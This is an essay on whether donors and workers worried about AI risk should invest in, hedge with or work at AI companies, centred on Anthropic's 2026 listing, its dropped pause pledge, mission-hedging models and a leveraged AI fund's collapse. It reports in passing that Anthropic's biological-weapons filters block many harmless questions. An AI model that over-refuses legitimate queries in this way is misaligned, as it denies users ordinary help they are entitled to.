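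Finally, a successful AI company may be able to warn governments more credibly than campaigners can, since regulation could cost it money. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause frontier development. By September, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent testing. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators suspected the companies of wanting public favour before their stock market listings and a say in their own rules. President Trump dismissed talk of the risks as a "HOAX" designed to help China. The warnings got attention, but sceptics could easily discount them because of the companies' commercial interests.

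### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who defend investing in Anthropic may mean that it is safer than its rivals, that its existence lowers the total risk, or that giving it another dollar lowers the total risk. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third. For example, Anthropic could be safer than its rivals and still raise the total risk by adding competition and speeding up AI development.

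An invented example shows how the first two can differ. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 12% if a rival does. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first and that, as in the earlier estimates, the risk rises by one percentage point for each year sooner that superintelligence arrives.

| What else Anthropic's existence changes | Risk without Anthropic | Risk with Anthropic | Difference |
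|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 10.8% | −1.2 points |
| Rivals copy its practices, cutting their risk to 11% | 12% | 10.1% | −1.9 points |
| Competition brings superintelligence forward by two years | 12% | 12.8% | +0.8 points |
| Its staff are not at rivals, whose risk they would have cut to 11% | 11% | 10.8% | −0.2 points |
| All three of these effects | 11% | 12.1% | +1.1 points |

Anthropic is safer than its rivals in every row of the table, but its existence raises the total risk in two of them. If it changed only the speed of development, it would have to make superintelligence arrive more than about 14 months sooner to do net harm.

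### Is Anthropic safer than its rivals?

Outside safety assessments mostly favour Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, the charity Jaan Tallinn co-founded, grades nine AI companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and led in five of the six areas, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Elon Musk's xAI got 0.65 and the French company Mistral 0.33, both failing grades. OpenAI led on risk assessment, which the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes to a broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers.

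The index relies on public data and on what the companies provide, so companies score better for publishing their safety work, and the grades may not reflect what happens inside. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic might also make a reader suspect bias, although the institute's chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, is one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, and the company received only a C+.

Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence than published policies, because a company that only wanted to look safe would avoid them. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. Anthropic's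 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1% of its revenue in one quarter of 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would leave, and Amodei says the clash could have seriously damaged the company's future.

The dispute shows that Anthropic is willing to lose money over some principles, though these were narrower than its earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Refusing to allow autonomous weapons is also only weak evidence that a company would stop training a model it might not be able to control.

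Amodei gave other examples in October 2026, in a long reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, so that selected partners could first use them to fix weaknesses in their software. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their looser filters. Zvi accepts that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks legitimate outside considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

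Anthropic's rivals have made sacrifices too. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that month, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both could be right, because an 8% chance of catastrophe, as in the invented example, is much better than 12% but still a terrible gamble.

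### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to the capabilities of its models. The version published in September 2023 committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind those capabilities, whatever its competitors did. This gave investors who feared AI a reason to think Anthropic differed from an ordinary company. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026.

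Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended the change by pointing out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also thought some of the old requirements had made staff concentrate on meeting a rule when other safety work would have reduced the risk more. The new version relies more on published plans, regular risk reports and outside review. Amodei likewise says the company needed flexibility.

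The main argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone falls behind while the others carry on. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and the faster pace then gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Rivals that copy Anthropic's good practices can presumably copy its retreats too, and by July 2026 other companies were also retreating from their promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

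Karnofsky's argument is reasonable if a lone pause would achieve little. But it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and had less influence over the industry than it has now. An investor who relied on that pledge has since learned that Anthropic's voluntary commitments last only while its leaders think them wise. Before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Carlsmith drew a similar lesson from earlier revisions of the policy. He thought some of the changes might have been reasonable, but that they showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies as competition increases.

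The company still promises to slow down when necessary. On the day of its listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The promise lacks a test that outsiders could apply. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the same complaint about an older commitment to sound the alarm if AI proved very hard to make safe, because Anthropic never explained what evidence would lead it to halt.

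### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company signed by at least 80 prominent people. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

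The signatories include Tegmark, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three Fields medalists in mathematics, and Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity would count against many of Anthropic's backers. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, saying that coalition members "disagree on almost everything". Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the wording is so vague that almost anyone could sign it. He has a point, because Verdon and a campaigner for a pause can both distrust Anthropic's power but cannot both want it to slow down for the same reasons. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk, and the specific charges deserve more attention.

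Anthropic's filing supports the charge about self-improvement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors each new version of Claude helps build the next, a "virtuous cycle" that could give it a competitive advantage. The charge about weakened pledges is also accurate, at least for the commitment to pause.

The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says it helped pass SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic had also given some congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that any such override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. Zvi still objected, in *Anthropic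 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding any state law.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked about the statement. A week later, on 25 November, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on self-improvement and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the limits should be.

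Even if every charge is true, Anthropic could be safer than its rivals. The signatories say that the rivals are racing too, and that Anthropic differs in presenting itself as a safety company. That difference matters a good deal to effective altruists, because people who fear AI would probably not give money or years of work to a company that showed no interest in their concerns. If they help Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and it behaves much like its rivals, that reputation speeds up the race.

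### Would the world be safer without it?

Carlsmith imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he felt worse about the version without it. He thought a frontier company was unusually well placed to do things like study alarming behaviour in its own models, publish safety research, set norms and support regulation, and that the benefits of this work outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He was about to join the company, though he also wrote that it had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment.

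He is less sure of this than he would like. The comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and some might be making OpenAI or Google safer, or advising governments. He worries that Anthropic has drawn too many safety researchers into one place, where they may think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. He also distrusts any account of its benefits that depends on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

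The best evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released comparable frameworks after it published its scaling policy, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic's does. But the evaluation group METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably led its rivals to publish sooner and influenced the form of their frameworks, but it is less likely that they would have published none without Anthropic.

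But Anthropic may also have sped up the race. Some early backers understood that it would study powerful models without releasing anything more capable than its rivals had. At first it behaved that way. It had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but waited until 2023 to offer it to the public. Yet in 2023 it was also seeking up to $5 billion to build models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", according to a leaked investor pitch that Vox describes. Amodei has said that by early 2026 Anthropic was several months ahead of everyone else.

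Carlsmith thinks that if Anthropic broke a commitment, that counts against trusting its other commitments. But he sees a difference between breaking a promise and being sincerely reluctant to do something, then changing one's mind. This difference matters much more for judging the founders' honesty than for estimating the total risk, since the frontier of AI capabilities advanced either way.

The critic who argued with Tallinn about his investments says Anthropic's founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" while they were still at OpenAI. Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, the critic says Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer for GPT-3, when students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues wanted to move more gradually. Amodei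 reasoned that OpenAI should build the models quickly, then hold them back while it made them safe. In early 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic also helped write a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, from which competitors could learn where to invest.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and that the essay ignored the company's safety research. Part of his confidence came from information he could not share. The critic had admitted that the essay was not a balanced analysis.

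Even if the critic's history is right, most of the damage came before Anthropic existed, and refusing to fund the company in 2021 would not have undone it. But the history weakens the argument that powerful AI was coming anyway. According to Hao, Google's executives and Chinese investors invested heavily in large language models only after ChatGPT succeeded. If so, people who thought they were joining an unstoppable race may have helped to start it. The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway is much stronger today, because several very rich companies would keep building it if Anthropic closed.

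### What an extra dollar does

Anthropic already exists, so the case for investing in it in 2026 depends on whether a bigger Anthropic would be better than a slightly smaller one. Neither the company's safety grades nor Carlsmith's comparison settles that.

The invented example gives a rough idea of how much investors' money would have to improve Anthropic's chance of building superintelligence first. At the earlier rate of $2,200 per second of acceleration, the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised while going public would bring progress forward by about 1.7 years and add 1.7 percentage points to the risk. In the example, superintelligence is four points safer if Anthropic builds it first. To offset the added risk, the money would have to raise Anthropic's chance of being first by about 42 percentage points, from 30% to 72%. An increase that large is hard to believe, particularly if rivals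 respond by raising more money. But if only a tenth of the acceleration spreads to the industry as a whole, an increase of about four points would be enough.

A company's spending on safety could also offset the risk from investing in it. By the earlier estimates, between $14,000 and $1.4 million of safety work would cancel the risk from $1 million of new capital. Anthropic would need to put only 1.4% of the extra money into research that useful at the low end of the range, but even all of it would be too little at the high end. The calculation depends on how the company divides an additional dollar, which may be quite different from how it divides its whole budget. Jasmine Sun, a journalist quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, expects the company to spend the proceeds of the listing on computing power so that it can reach self-improvement before its rivals.

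Amodei, however, told CNBC that AI-assisted research would let a company that used to drive at 60 miles an hour go at 200, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of its new capacity to build models properly. If it does, money does not determine its speed, and an extra dollar does less harm than the estimates suggest. So far there is little evidence of such restraint. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

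The answer also depends on where the money would otherwise go. Someone choosing between investing in a private round at OpenAI and buying the same amount of new Anthropic shares only needs to believe that Anthropic is the safer of the two, because the industry gets the same amount of money either way. Someone choosing between new Anthropic shares and government bonds needs to believe that more money for Anthropic makes everyone safer, which is much harder to defend. For a buyer of existing shares, neither belief makes much difference, because so little of their money reaches the company.

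## Should donors who fear AI hold AI shares as a hedge?

Buying existing shares sends very little money to an AI company, so a donor who fears AI might own some purely to fund later donations. Some effective altruists think such a donor has a special reason to choose AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, safety work becomes more urgent and AI companies probably become more valuable, so the donor has the most to give when donations are most needed. Supporters call this mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse.

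### Tobacco shares for a cancer charity

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed this strategy for charitable foundations in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Roth Tran argued that some foundations would do better to buy more shares in companies they object to, whereas most either sell such shares or let their investment managers ignore the charity's mission. Suppose a foundation that fights lung cancer owns tobacco shares. Because the shares rise when smoking increases, the foundation has more to spend when the problem is bigger, and less when smoking declines and there is less to do.

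In her model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. A shock then changes both the value of the assets and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. For a donor too small to use up the best opportunities, the result comes down to a short formula:

Expected good = (average return × average good per dollar) + covariance of the two

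The covariance is positive if the asset tends to do well when a dollar does more good, and negative if the opposite is true. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of risks specific to one company or industry, but a foundation may want more of such a risk if it pays off when a dollar does more good.

All this depends on a dollar doing more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Each additional amount of harm may matter more than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the charity's work may remove a fixed fraction of the harm. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

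She also lists drawbacks that could outweigh the benefit. The investment might help the company, offend the foundation's donors or feel wrong to the people running it. She thought buying shares from other investors usually gave the company negligible help, and found that 64% of American private foundations had received no donations in 2011 and so had no donors to offend. But she didn't claim to have refuted divestment. She told the American Economic Association that hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with no particular climate mission, for example, has no reason to hedge with oil shares.

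Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, extended the idea in 2018 to individual donors, careers and government budgets, and suggested AI as one of its best uses. He illustrated it with an invented climate donor who has $1 million to invest and thinks mild and severe warming are equally likely. Ordinary investments earn the donor $50,000 in either case, while oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Each $1,000 donated buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. The oil shares earn less on average ($35,000 rather than $50,000), but donating the earnings buys more years of healthy life on average (3,050 rather than 2,750) because more of the money arrives when donations achieve the most.

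*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* treats hedging as one case of a broader strategy, which Holden Karnofsky described as having "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable". The strategy can apply even when the donor's problem isn't getting worse. If a donor's money did more good when AI went slowly, the same reasoning would favor avoiding AI shares.

### When a dollar does more good

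Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that AI advances fast. AI shares triple if it does and fall to 0.8 times their starting value if it doesn't, so each dollar invested in them becomes $1.46 on average. An index fund turns each dollar into $1.46 either way, so the two investments have the same average return. A donated dollar does 1 unit of good if AI advances slowly.

| Good done by a donated dollar if AI advances fast | Expected good per dollar in AI shares | Expected good per dollar in the index fund |
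|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.36 | 1.90 |
| 1 unit | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 units | 1.01 | 1.24 |

In the first row, AI shares do 24% more good than the index fund with the same average return. Hillebrandt had this case in mind, where faster AI makes safety work more urgent. The last row could describe a world in which fast AI has made many other safety donors rich. They have already funded the best projects, so one more dollar achieves little, and the donor would have done better with the index fund.

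The table also assumes that a donor's last dollar does as much good as their first, which is roughly true of someone giving $10,000 but not of someone giving $10 billion. If each doubling of a large donor's budget instead adds the same amount of good, and money is twice as useful when AI advances fast, that donor should still hedge, but with only about 51% of their money in AI shares and the rest in the index fund.

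### A hedge or a bet?

People often buy AI shares because they think the market underestimates AI, which is a separate argument from hedging. If share prices reflect a 30% chance of fast AI but the true chance is 40%, each dollar put into AI shares in the example becomes $1.68 on average, 15% more than in the index fund. That higher return would appeal even to someone who has never worried about AI, whereas a mission hedger may want the shares even if the market has priced them correctly.

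Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued for the bet in 2024, when about half of his share investments were in AI companies. He estimated that AI companies made up about 5% of the stock market and could grow to more than half of it if AI transformed the economy. Their shares would then outperform the index about tenfold, so a donor who held only the index would miss 90% of the possible gains. This estimate overstates the gain for existing shareholders, because growing companies issue new shares and some of the winners may not have listed yet.

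The bet also requires the donor to know something that professional investors don't. Effective altruists took AI seriously early, and those who bought AI shares for that reason have often done very well. But Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, and its investors have read a prospectus full of warnings about how powerful AI might become. The market is now much less likely to have overlooked that possibility. A donor relying on mispricing should be able to explain what other buyers still get wrong.

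### Michael Dickens's model

In 2022, Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for effective altruists, built the most detailed model of hedging against AI. He considered a donor who sells a little of an existing investment, such as a founder's stake in a technology company. The donor can hedge by putting the money into a basket of AI shares, or can buy the diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk. He used the model to estimate which option would do more good with the next dollar, given how AI progress affects the value of donations.

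Dickens assumed that AI shares would return 7% a year on average, with a volatility of 25%. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how widely they vary.) A global mix of shares and bonds would return 5%, with a volatility of 9%. The donor is willing to accept a volatility of 30% and can borrow at 2% to invest more. Because the global mix is steadier, the donor can borrow far more to invest in it before reaching that limit. At 30% volatility, the global mix would return about 12% a year and the AI shares about 8%.

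The hedge has to make up that gap of four percentage points by paying out when money is more useful. How well it can do so depends on two things that are hard to measure. The first is how unpredictable AI progress is, since steady progress leaves little to hedge against. Dickens's estimates of this, based on industry revenues, AI test scores and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, ranged from 4% to 20% a year. The second is the correlation between AI shares and AI progress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move together exactly. Between 2008 and 2021, an index of chip companies had a correlation of only 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Dickens thought a carefully chosen hedge might reach 0.5 at best.

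| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging beats the global mix |
|---|---|
| 20% a year | 0.25 or more |
| 15% a year | 0.3 or more |
| 10% a year | 0.5 or more |
| Less than 10% a year | No plausible correlation |

An off-the-shelf hedge with a correlation of about 0.2 fails in every row of the table. Dickens preferred a portfolio tilted towards cheap shares and shares whose prices had been rising, which he expected to return 9% before borrowing. Hedging did worse than that portfolio even under optimistic assumptions, and also in a version of the model where the donor's wealth simply grows until transformative AI arrives. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar.

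A few changes would reverse the result. Most of the global mix's advantage comes from borrowing, and Dickens thought that donors who cannot borrow should probably do some hedging. Most people with ordinary savings cannot borrow this way, and many others would be unwilling to borrow several times their wealth even if a broker let them. Hedging also beats the global mix if AI shares return one percentage point a year more than the market, assuming that AI progress has 10% volatility and a correlation of 0.2. To beat Dickens's preferred portfolio, AI shares would need 10 extra points under those assumptions, or 3 under more favourable ones.

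Dickens acknowledged that the measured correlations are the weakest part of his model. They rest on about a dozen yearly observations from a time when AI was a small part of Google's business and few companies worked only on AI. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose revenue comes almost entirely from AI models, so a better hedge is probably available. But Dickens also assumed that almost nobody was hedging AI on purpose. If AI safety donors already hold large stakes in AI companies, another dollar in AI shares is worth less than his model implies.

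### What volatility costs

An investment that gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next ends up 9% below where it started. One that gains and loses 15% ends up only about 2% down. Large swings therefore reduce the rate at which money compounds, even if the average yearly return stays the same. As an approximation:

Compound growth = average yearly return − half the square of the standard deviation

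Dickens applied this to a market portfolio with a standard deviation of 15% and a compound growth rate of 5% a year. Half the square of 15% is about 1.1%, so the average yearly return must be about 6.1%. An AI portfolio with the same average return and a standard deviation of 30% loses 4.5 points to volatility and compounds at 1.6%. Over ten years, $1 million typically grows to $1.63 million in the market portfolio and $1.17 million in the AI portfolio.

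Those are typical outcomes. The average is about $1.8 million for both portfolios, because a few very lucky AI investors raise it. Small donors can reasonably go by the average, since their last dollar does about as much good as their first. A donor large enough to run out of good projects should give more weight to the typical outcome, because the gains in the luckiest cases would do less good per dollar.

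Dickens made this point in response to another effective altruist's simple model of hedging. In that model, if advanced AI arrives soon, AI shares return 20% a year for ten years and money is ten times as useful. Hedging was as good as earning an extra 2% a year, but once Dickens allowed for volatility, it was as bad as losing 1.1% a year. If money were 100 times as useful when AI arrives soon, hedging would instead be as good as earning an extra 24% a year. Nobody knows whether the right multiple is 10, 100 or less than one, and that uncertainty affects the value of hedging far more than anything about the shares does.

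### Will the money arrive?

A hedge against fast AI has to pay out while there is still time to spend the money. Hillebrandt thought the strategy suited a gradual transition, in which AI companies earn large profits for some years before their systems become dangerous. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within months, the donor might never turn the gains into research. Even in a slower transition, he noted, the value of donations might rise for a while and then fall as it became too late to do much.

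AI shares could also crash in the situations the donor fears most. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a short forum post from 2026, suggests that donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to collapse. An accident might lead governments to shut down data centres just as they became willing to listen to safety researchers. The post mentions the objection that AI shares would more likely fall because the technology had disappointed, but its author thinks the technical evidence points the other way.

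The two-outcome example shows the problem if the 30% chance of fast AI is split into a 20% chance that it goes smoothly and a 10% chance that it goes badly. AI shares return 4.5 times the investment in the smooth case and nothing in the bad case, so they still average $1.46 per dollar invested. A donated dollar does 1 unit of good in the smooth case and 4 in the bad one, so money is still twice as useful on average when AI is fast. But AI shares now do only 1.46 units of good, against 1.90 for an index fund that returns $1.46 in every case. Shares that follow the speed of AI are therefore a poor hedge for a donor who mainly worries about how it goes.

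Finally, donors may be unable to sell. Jaan Tallinn has had trouble selling his Anthropic shares, and employees and early investors in any private company face the same problem. Before Anthropic listed, even the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had a multibillion-dollar stake, could not sell part of it in an emergency. In July 2026 it tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake to two venture firms, but the deal fell through, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Listed shares are much easier to sell, but a donor who intends to hedge should decide in advance when to sell, because there will always be a reason to wait for a higher price.

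### Donors who already own too much AI

Donors who hedge this way assume that their cause will be short of money when AI does well. For AI safety, the opposite may now be true. About 95% of Tallinn's fortune is in Anthropic, and other major donors and many staff who have made charitable pledges also have stakes in it. AI safety will therefore have several very rich funders if Anthropic thrives, and all of them will have less to give if it fails.

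A writer on AI safety funding argued in 2026, before Anthropic listed, that donors should therefore sell most of their Anthropic shares as soon as they could. The writer guessed that about 7% of the company would end up paying for good AI safety work, and that more than $100 billion in today's money might eventually be available for it. Donors were giving about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Funding those nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would take only about $7 billion in today's money. If these guesses are even roughly right, an extra dollar will do less good in a world where Anthropic succeeds, as in the last row of the earlier table.

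The writer's second reason to sell was that donors could earn more elsewhere, mainly by borrowing to buy other AI shares. The writer considered this reason about five times as important as the first, though some collaborators disagreed. The writer expected AI companies to grow from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, a 15-fold gain for an average AI investor. A skilled investor who borrowed aggressively and paid no tax might increase their share of the world's wealth 400-fold. The writer called that figure unstable. Others pointed out that the best investments cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars from donors, and that heavy borrowing can wipe out an investor whose forecast is only slightly wrong.

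The first reason is more persuasive than the second. Spreading money across many investments makes it less likely that everyone will run short at once, even if nobody can find a 400-fold return. However, the writer estimated that selling a tenth of the company over six months might lower Anthropic's share price by 8%, which would hurt the remaining shareholders. Selling need not weaken the founders' control, because they hold it through their Class F share.

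Donors could also give the money away now. The same writer roughly estimates that donating $1 billion to AI safety nonprofits today would do as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. If donors instead invested the money at their usual returns and later spent it on computing power for safety research, the benefit would equal a cut of about 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 if they invested unusually well. The estimates for later spending are very uncertain, but a donor who accepts them should give more now, even if AI shares are an excellent hedge.

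All this applies less to a small donor who has no AI shares and cares about something the new AI wealth is unlikely to fund. Someone who thinks governments should halt AI development, for example, may doubt that Anthropic's shareholders will ever fund a campaign for a halt. Such a campaign could well need more money if AI advances faster, so a modest holding of AI shares might be a sensible hedge. The donor still has to consider how much other people will give to the same work, because a hedge that makes sense if only one donor holds it may be useless when all the others already do.

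### Are leveraged AI funds worse than Anthropic shares?

The proposal to move money from Anthropic into leveraged AI investments (those made with borrowed money) met a moral objection as well as a financial one. One participant in the discussion thought these investments seemed "much worse for the world" than keeping Anthropic shares. The proposal's writer agreed that they were worse than a broad index fund but asked why they were worse than Anthropic. The critic replied that keeping shares one already owns has almost no effect, whereas the fund Situational Awareness probably speeds up the development of better chips. Another participant, Dickens, thought that buying listed shares had little effect on AI either way.

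The estimates for existing shares give a rough idea of how large the effect is. If $1 of demand adds $1 to a company's value, buying $1 million of its shares helps it raise about $20,000. Investing $1 million in a fund that borrows enough to hold three times that amount in AI shares would help AI companies raise about $60,000. If a donor sold $1 million of Anthropic shares to make that investment, the sale would reduce what Anthropic could raise by about $20,000, so AI companies overall could raise about $40,000 more.

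Offsetting the expected deaths from that much extra funding would take about $138,000 in donations to global health. The fund would have to earn at least 14% more than the Anthropic shares for the move to do any good. If demand barely affects prices, as Berk and van Binsbergen found, the fund would need to earn less than 1% more. The critic is right that leverage adds to the harm, but a fund that did as well as the writer hoped would easily make up for that harm.

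The harm is greater if the fund buys shares in companies that need outside money to build factories and data centres, or invests in start-ups directly. Situational Awareness did some of both, holding shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix as well as its stake in Anthropic.

### Two falls in 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund Situational Awareness after writing a widely read essay predicting rapid progress in AI. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* puts the fund's reported return for the first half of 2026 at 439%. By then the fund managed as much as $45 billion and had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital.

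In late July, investors worried that spending on AI infrastructure was not producing clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. A fund that holds shares worth three times its own money loses 90% of that money if those shares fall by 30%. The banks that had lent to Situational Awareness demanded more collateral, so the fund sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Rivals who had worked out what it owned bet against the same shares. Roytburg reports that the fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price. The fund lost 67% that month and was left with about $10 billion, including the Anthropic stake.

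Investors who had been in the fund since January were still up about 80% for the year, but anyone who joined at the start of July had lost two-thirds of their money. The market recovered soon after the sale, but by then the fund no longer owned most of the shares. A donor who had used the fund as a hedge could have been right about AI and still lost money meant for safety work.

The collapse also affected investors outside the fund. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026) that the trading firm Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade, as the fund's troubles dragged down share prices. This loss is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates of how much demand moves prices, at least when a very large fund has to sell quickly.

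AI shares fell again in the autumn, when investors' doubts about AI spending returned. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December.

In 2024, Todd had warned that a crash in AI shares could noticeably reduce funding for AI safety, though probably by less than in 2023, after the cryptocurrency crash. He was partly reassured that a crash would probably mean slower AI and therefore less urgent risks. That is little reassurance about the autumn fall in share prices, because AI development did not appear to be slowing. METR had found Anthropic working about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two months is too short to judge a hedge that a donor might hold for a decade, and early investors in Anthropic still had large gains. But a donor who had planned to sell chip shares in December to pay for safety research would have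 had about a quarter less to give than in September, while the research needed just as much funding.

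## Is working for an AI company better or worse than investing in it?

Working for an AI company can do much more harm or much more good than investing in it. Buying listed shares gives the company almost nothing, while taking a job there gives it years of skilled work. But employees, unlike small shareholders, can choose work that makes AI safer, see what goes on inside the company, and object or resign if they dislike what they see.

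### What one more engineer adds

People who work at AI companies sometimes defend the choice as investors do, by saying that someone else would take their place. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives several reasons to doubt this. An employer that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so they may do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so another willing worker lets them get more done. 80,000 Hours also thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much, and that under common-sense morality people should avoid harmful work even if someone else would do it.

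One researcher's effect can be roughly compared with an investor's. An expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add about one part in 6,000 to the field. If AI progress speeds up in proportion, a year of that person's work brings advanced AI forward by about 88 minutes. By the earlier estimates, nearly $12 million of new capital would have the same effect, and either would lead to about 13,300 expected deaths. The expert used the attendance figure to show how little one person matters, and also believed that faster progress now does little harm to safety. But if a year's acceleration adds a percentage point to the risk of extinction, a six-thousandth of that is not trivial.

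If the next candidate would have done the job 90% as well, the engineer adds only a tenth as much, or about 1,330 expected deaths. That is still slightly more than the estimate for investing $1 million in a private round when nobody else would have supplied the money. The displaced candidate, like a displaced investor, will also look for another opportunity. If they fill a rival's job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the industry gains nearly a full engineer.

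The count of 6,000 is crude. Many of those authors were academics whose work had little to do with frontier models, so an engineer at a frontier company may matter more than the calculation implies. But the field has grown since 2021, and companies are close to automating much of their research, so one person may matter less.

### "It's complicated"

80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, directly through research or indirectly by making the company more successful. It advises people to avoid those jobs, including sales, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. It published this review in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024.

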